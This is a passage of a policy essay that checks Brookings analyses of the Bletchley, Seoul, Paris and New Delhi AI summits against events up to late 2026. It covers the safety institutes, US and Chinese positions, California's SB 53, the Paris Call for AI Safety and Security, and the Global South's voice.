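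In the 2025 paper, Kerry and colleagues argue explicitly against a central body, a position only implied in the 2024 article. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the founders of OpenAI had called for an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Kerry and colleagues consider this premature. They point out that AI, unlike nuclear energy, is a general-purpose technology, and that it raises questions of security, trade, privacy and development that interest different groups of countries. They expect bureaucracy and geopolitical tension to slow any single large body, and prefer a "network of networks", in which several groups work on the same problem and the failure of one does not stop the rest.

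The analysis's best evidence is the G7's work on AI. The group took up the subject in 2016 and passed it to the OECD, whose 2019 principles influenced the G20. In 2023 the G7 produced the Hiroshima code within months. Forty-nine governments outside the group have since backed it, and the OECD has built a system for companies to report on how they follow it. This history shows that a small group can write rules quickly and that others will adopt them, but it does not show that the rules changed how anyone builds AI.

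The comparison with the internet is weaker. The Brookings analysis cites Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of its membership. Ten institutes can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so information could spread much faster. But the law counts possible connections, and governments that compete over AI have reasons to withhold some findings. The analysis acknowledges that the internet also spread harmful material, and that engineers had to add security and privacy later.

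The paper treats the summits and institutes, which Meltzer and Triolo's 2024 article had called a potential "key building block", as one network among many. It assigns much of the work on common standards to technical bodies such as the joint AI committee of the two main international standards organisations, which has members from 59 countries and had already published 21 standards. The paper also has lower expectations of China than the 2024 article did. It argues that like-minded allies will cooperate most deeply and that wider groups will find only narrow common ground. The exception is military AI, where it argues that nothing broader is possible until the United States and China agree.

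Roger Cochetti asked Michelle Donelan in 2023 about rivals who ignore the rules, and a network still offers no good answer. The 2024 Brookings analysis supports overlap between groups partly because it allows "natural experiments", in which some efforts succeed and others fail. That works when failures do little harm and are easy to see, but if one country's weak rules let a dangerous model out, the others would suffer too.

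Three of the four authors returned to the subject with Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, which reports on a discussion that the forum held in April 2026. The participants did not regard the growing number of rules and codes as a problem in itself, but some complained about the effort of reconciling them, which falls hardest on small organisations and public bodies. This effort is a drawback of the overlap that the 2025 paper counts as a strength. The participants also described disclosure as the foundation of voluntary frameworks. Their remarks are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many spoke for companies that would have to make the disclosures.

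### Promises and conduct

Meltzer and Triolo worked mainly from published agreements, which establish who signed, what they promised and how the wording changed between one summit and the next. The agreements also show which promises outsiders can check. Anyone could see in February 2025 whether a company had published a safety framework. Outsiders would find it much harder to know whether the company later held back a model that crossed one of its thresholds, because the company does the testing and may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase the risk if published.

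Companies may also fail to follow through on an agreement. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access. Meltzer and Triolo, writing five months later, do not mention this. They do mention the American institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which are evidence that the two companies were willing to be tested, but one would have to ask the institute or the companies whether the testers received a model in time to affect its release.

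## How the assessments compare with events since the 2024 analysis

Events since October 2024 have settled much of what Joshua Meltzer and Paul Triolo were unsure about in their article. Six judgments by Brookings authors and guests are specific enough to check against the record up to December 2026. Most are warnings or conditions for success, which cannot strictly come true or false, but one can ask whether they addressed the problem that mattered.

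Later events can show that a forecast was right without showing that the Bletchley summit influenced the outcome. Donald Trump would presumably have revoked Biden's executive order even if the summit had never taken place. Showing the summit's influence requires more specific evidence, such as a law that borrows from a document the summit commissioned, and there is little of it.

### The summits' focus on safety

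In their 2024 Brookings Institution article, Meltzer and Triolo wrote that a continued focus on safety was key to the summits' success. They hoped the Paris summit would show how governments could address safety and support innovation together.

The Paris summit went badly by that standard. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and that President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment. Participating organisations presented the companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and Yoshua Bengio's scientific report was discussed in a back room. Present-day harms also got little attention. This is the account of a disappointed participant who wanted the Bletchley programme to continue and admits he misjudged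 the politics.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 did not return to the original subject. Its declaration called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational" but contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

Cameron Kerry and Elham Tabassi discussed this shift in the February 2026 Brookings podcast, and neither treated it as a failure. Tabassi called the work at Bletchley necessary groundwork and said more countries had since joined and wanted to discuss using AI as well as preventing harm. Kerry described existential risks as important but "somewhat abstract and longer term", and said many countries were more concerned with gaining access to the technology and benefiting from it. By Meltzer and Triolo's standard, the summit series had lost its focus, but Kerry and Tabassi thought it had broadened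 for good reasons.

Kerry's description of these risks as longer-term looked weaker by the autumn. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported. On 9 November, Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration by governments and companies that covers dangerous misuse and loss of control. A special summit on AI safety followed in Barbados two weeks later.

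All three took place outside the series that began at Bletchley. After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued against steering the Indian summit back to safety and said the subject needed separate talks. That is closer to what happened than anything in the 2024 article. Meltzer and Triolo were right about the summits' weak point but did not consider that safety diplomacy might continue without the summits.

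### Common tests and thresholds

Meltzer and Triolo also said that the safety institutes would have to agree on how to test models and on how much risk is too much. The institutes have made some progress on testing. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint testing exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1, and learned that small differences in method can change a result.

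In February 2026, Tabassi, who worked at the American standards agency NIST for 26 years, still put testing standards first among the gaps. She said governments and buyers lack reliable benchmarks. Developers broadly agree that they should disclose how they tested a model, but have not agreed on what to disclose, in how much detail or in what format. Most guidance also focuses on the model, but many failures happen in the settings where people use it. Miranda Bogen made the same point in 2023, using hospital software as an example.

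There is much less to report on thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the Paris Call sets no shared risk limits. But its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format.

At the Barbados summit on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that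 he told the Security Council the next day that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluation. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready by February 2025, so Meltzer and Triolo were right to treat this work as unfinished.

The assessments did not predict what would happen to the institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The international network also dropped "safety" from its name.

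CAISI kept testing models. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that it announced pre-deployment agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in addition to those with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and NIST is only consulted. It sets a period for access before release, which the Bletchley plan did not, but doesn't mention the testing that plan described. Tanner and her co-authors could not tell whether the new arrangement would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them.

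Their article, published in August, also summarises a private discussion that the Forum for Cooperation on AI held on 23 July. The remarks are again anonymous and do not represent a Brookings position. Participants generally wanted independent evaluators beyond the government institutes, and more data on how models behave in actual use. Several wanted continuous assessment.

They also complained that outsiders could see little of how developers manage risks internally. One participant cited a recent breach of internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The summary attributes the breach to OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models. If that account is right, it shows a gap in pre-deployment testing, because the harm came before any release. The Paris Call covers part of this gap, since its companies promised shutdown mechanisms that also work during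 training and internal use.

### The American election

Meltzer and Triolo had warned that the election could change American participation. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three weeks later in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted the summit statement leave out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. The United States still declined to sign, and Reuters reported that it gave no immediate reason.

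This is probably the best judgment in the article, though Meltzer and Triolo offered it as a caution rather than a prediction. Their expectation that Kamala Harris would have kept funding the work cannot be checked.

Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement was a surprise, since the article had counted the Labour government as a supporter of the process. But Britain objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A government could refuse to sign because it wanted more on security, so the Paris signatures do not reliably show which governments cared about safety.

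The United States did not withdraw entirely from international discussions of AI, either. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and a White House adviser spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, mostly about adoption and economic growth. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris Call discussions, according to Stanciuc, although the United States did not sign. In September Trump had a group of technology executives sign an agreement that *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes as relying mainly on self-regulation.

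Participants in the July discussion also mentioned the government's hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which had left partner countries anxious about their access to American AI. Meltzer and Triolo did not consider that a Trump administration might reject the language of safety and still hold back a model.

### China's choices

Meltzer and Triolo expected China's role to be one of the main issues before the Paris summit. The table shows which of four governments joined each of the main agreements.

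| Agreement | United States | United Kingdom | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Yes | No | No |

In Paris, China was among 61 countries that signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that China and the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that every G7 member endorsed it.

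The two texts China signed after Seoul are broad, and much of their content concerns access and development. This fits Meltzer and Triolo's suspicion that Beijing was wary of a Western view of AI governance. But China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which is more concerned with extreme risks than either text. The simpler pattern is that China joins large gatherings and stays out of smaller, mostly Western groups. Kerry, Meltzer and their co-authors predicted something similar in their 2025 paper.

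The 2024 article considered whether China would join a process led by others but missed the possibility that it would build its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. At the AI for Good summit in Geneva that month, a Chinese research academy also invited organisations worldwide to pool their capacity for evaluating models.

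Tanner and colleagues report that speakers in the Forum's discussion saw more optics than clear commitments in the new organisation, which had no Western members and few African ones. Some thought China had done more for other countries by releasing open models. Several also worried about Pax Silica, a parallel American initiative through which 24 signatories cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. They feared that Pax Silica and the new organisation would together push other governments to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

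One hopeful sign is that, according to participants, the categories of risk in Bengio's reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) also appear in Chinese AI law. The scientific work begun at Bletchley may therefore have influenced a country that stays out of the institutes' network. The evidence is thin, because these are fairly obvious ways to sort the risks and Chinese regulators were writing AI rules before the first report came out.

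### From promises to law

The 2024 article tied the prospect of binding rules to American legislation, and mentioned that Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had suggested in August 2024 that a federal law could come soon. The White House has since moved away from binding rules, and Executive Order 14409 expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release.

Meltzer and Triolo were right to watch California. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed another bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies had promised to publish such a framework, and the law now requires those it covers to do so. Developers still choose their own thresholds, but California can now penalise them for breaking their own rules, even if those rules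 are lax.

SB 53 also provides the clearest link between Bletchley and a binding rule. Tanner and her co-authors write that its reporting provisions draw on California's own report on frontier AI and on the international scientific report, which Britain commissioned at the summit. The international report was therefore useful to the people writing the law, but California might have passed such a law without it, since SB 1047 suggests that legislators there were already determined to do so.

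The summits had less influence on the European Union's rules, because most of the AI Act was already drafted by November 2023. The act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The EU has since postponed the obligations for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months. European law has therefore applied to the models that preoccupied the Bletchley delegates sooner than to many of the everyday systems that worried Bogen.

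Internationally, the promises are still voluntary. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by Government.nl, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This adds little in a country whose authorities have set none. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the declaration does not specify who decides when that is. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth.

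Only four of the ten companies in the Bletchley testing plan signed the Paris declaration: Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google and Meta were among the six that did not. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and states that the declaration is open to new endorsements, while the Dutch copy also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The wording also varies slightly. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds verification.

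Tabassi had said in the podcast that most enforcement was still national and that governments had very few tools for holding a company to account across borders. The Paris Call does not change that. The 2025 Brookings paper had treated the G7's reporting system as a model for others. Ministers updated the system in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not refer to it in the texts they adopted at Évian in June.

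### The Global South

Chinasa Okolo argued in November 2023 that countries in the Global South needed a much stronger voice. They have had more opportunities to speak since then. India hosted the fourth summit, and in July 2026 the UN brought all 193 member states together with companies and civil society groups in Geneva. A 40-member scientific panel from every UN region reported to that meeting. More than one participant in the Forum's discussion thought Geneva was the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance.

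Those governments' requests help to explain why the summits moved away from safety. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the UN collected before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. Meltzer and Triolo's advice to keep the agenda narrow therefore conflicted to some extent with Okolo's advice to listen to more countries. The Brookings publications of 2023 and 2024 did not discuss this tension.

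The Barbados summit tried to accommodate both. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have a basic amount of computing power. The summit's closing document urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

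Tabassi had suggested judging such gains by who remains involved in the technical work and the standards bodies after a summit ends. Kenya's membership of the institutes' network is a good sign. The UN's dialogue is less secure, because its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

Okolo was also concerned with economic power, which has shifted much less. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. The New Delhi Declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, takes note of a charter on wider access to AI, but it is voluntary and non-binding.

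Okolo's call for labour protections has also made little progress. The Paris Call says that developers' reporting arrangements must protect their internal researchers, but it does not mention the people who label the training data.
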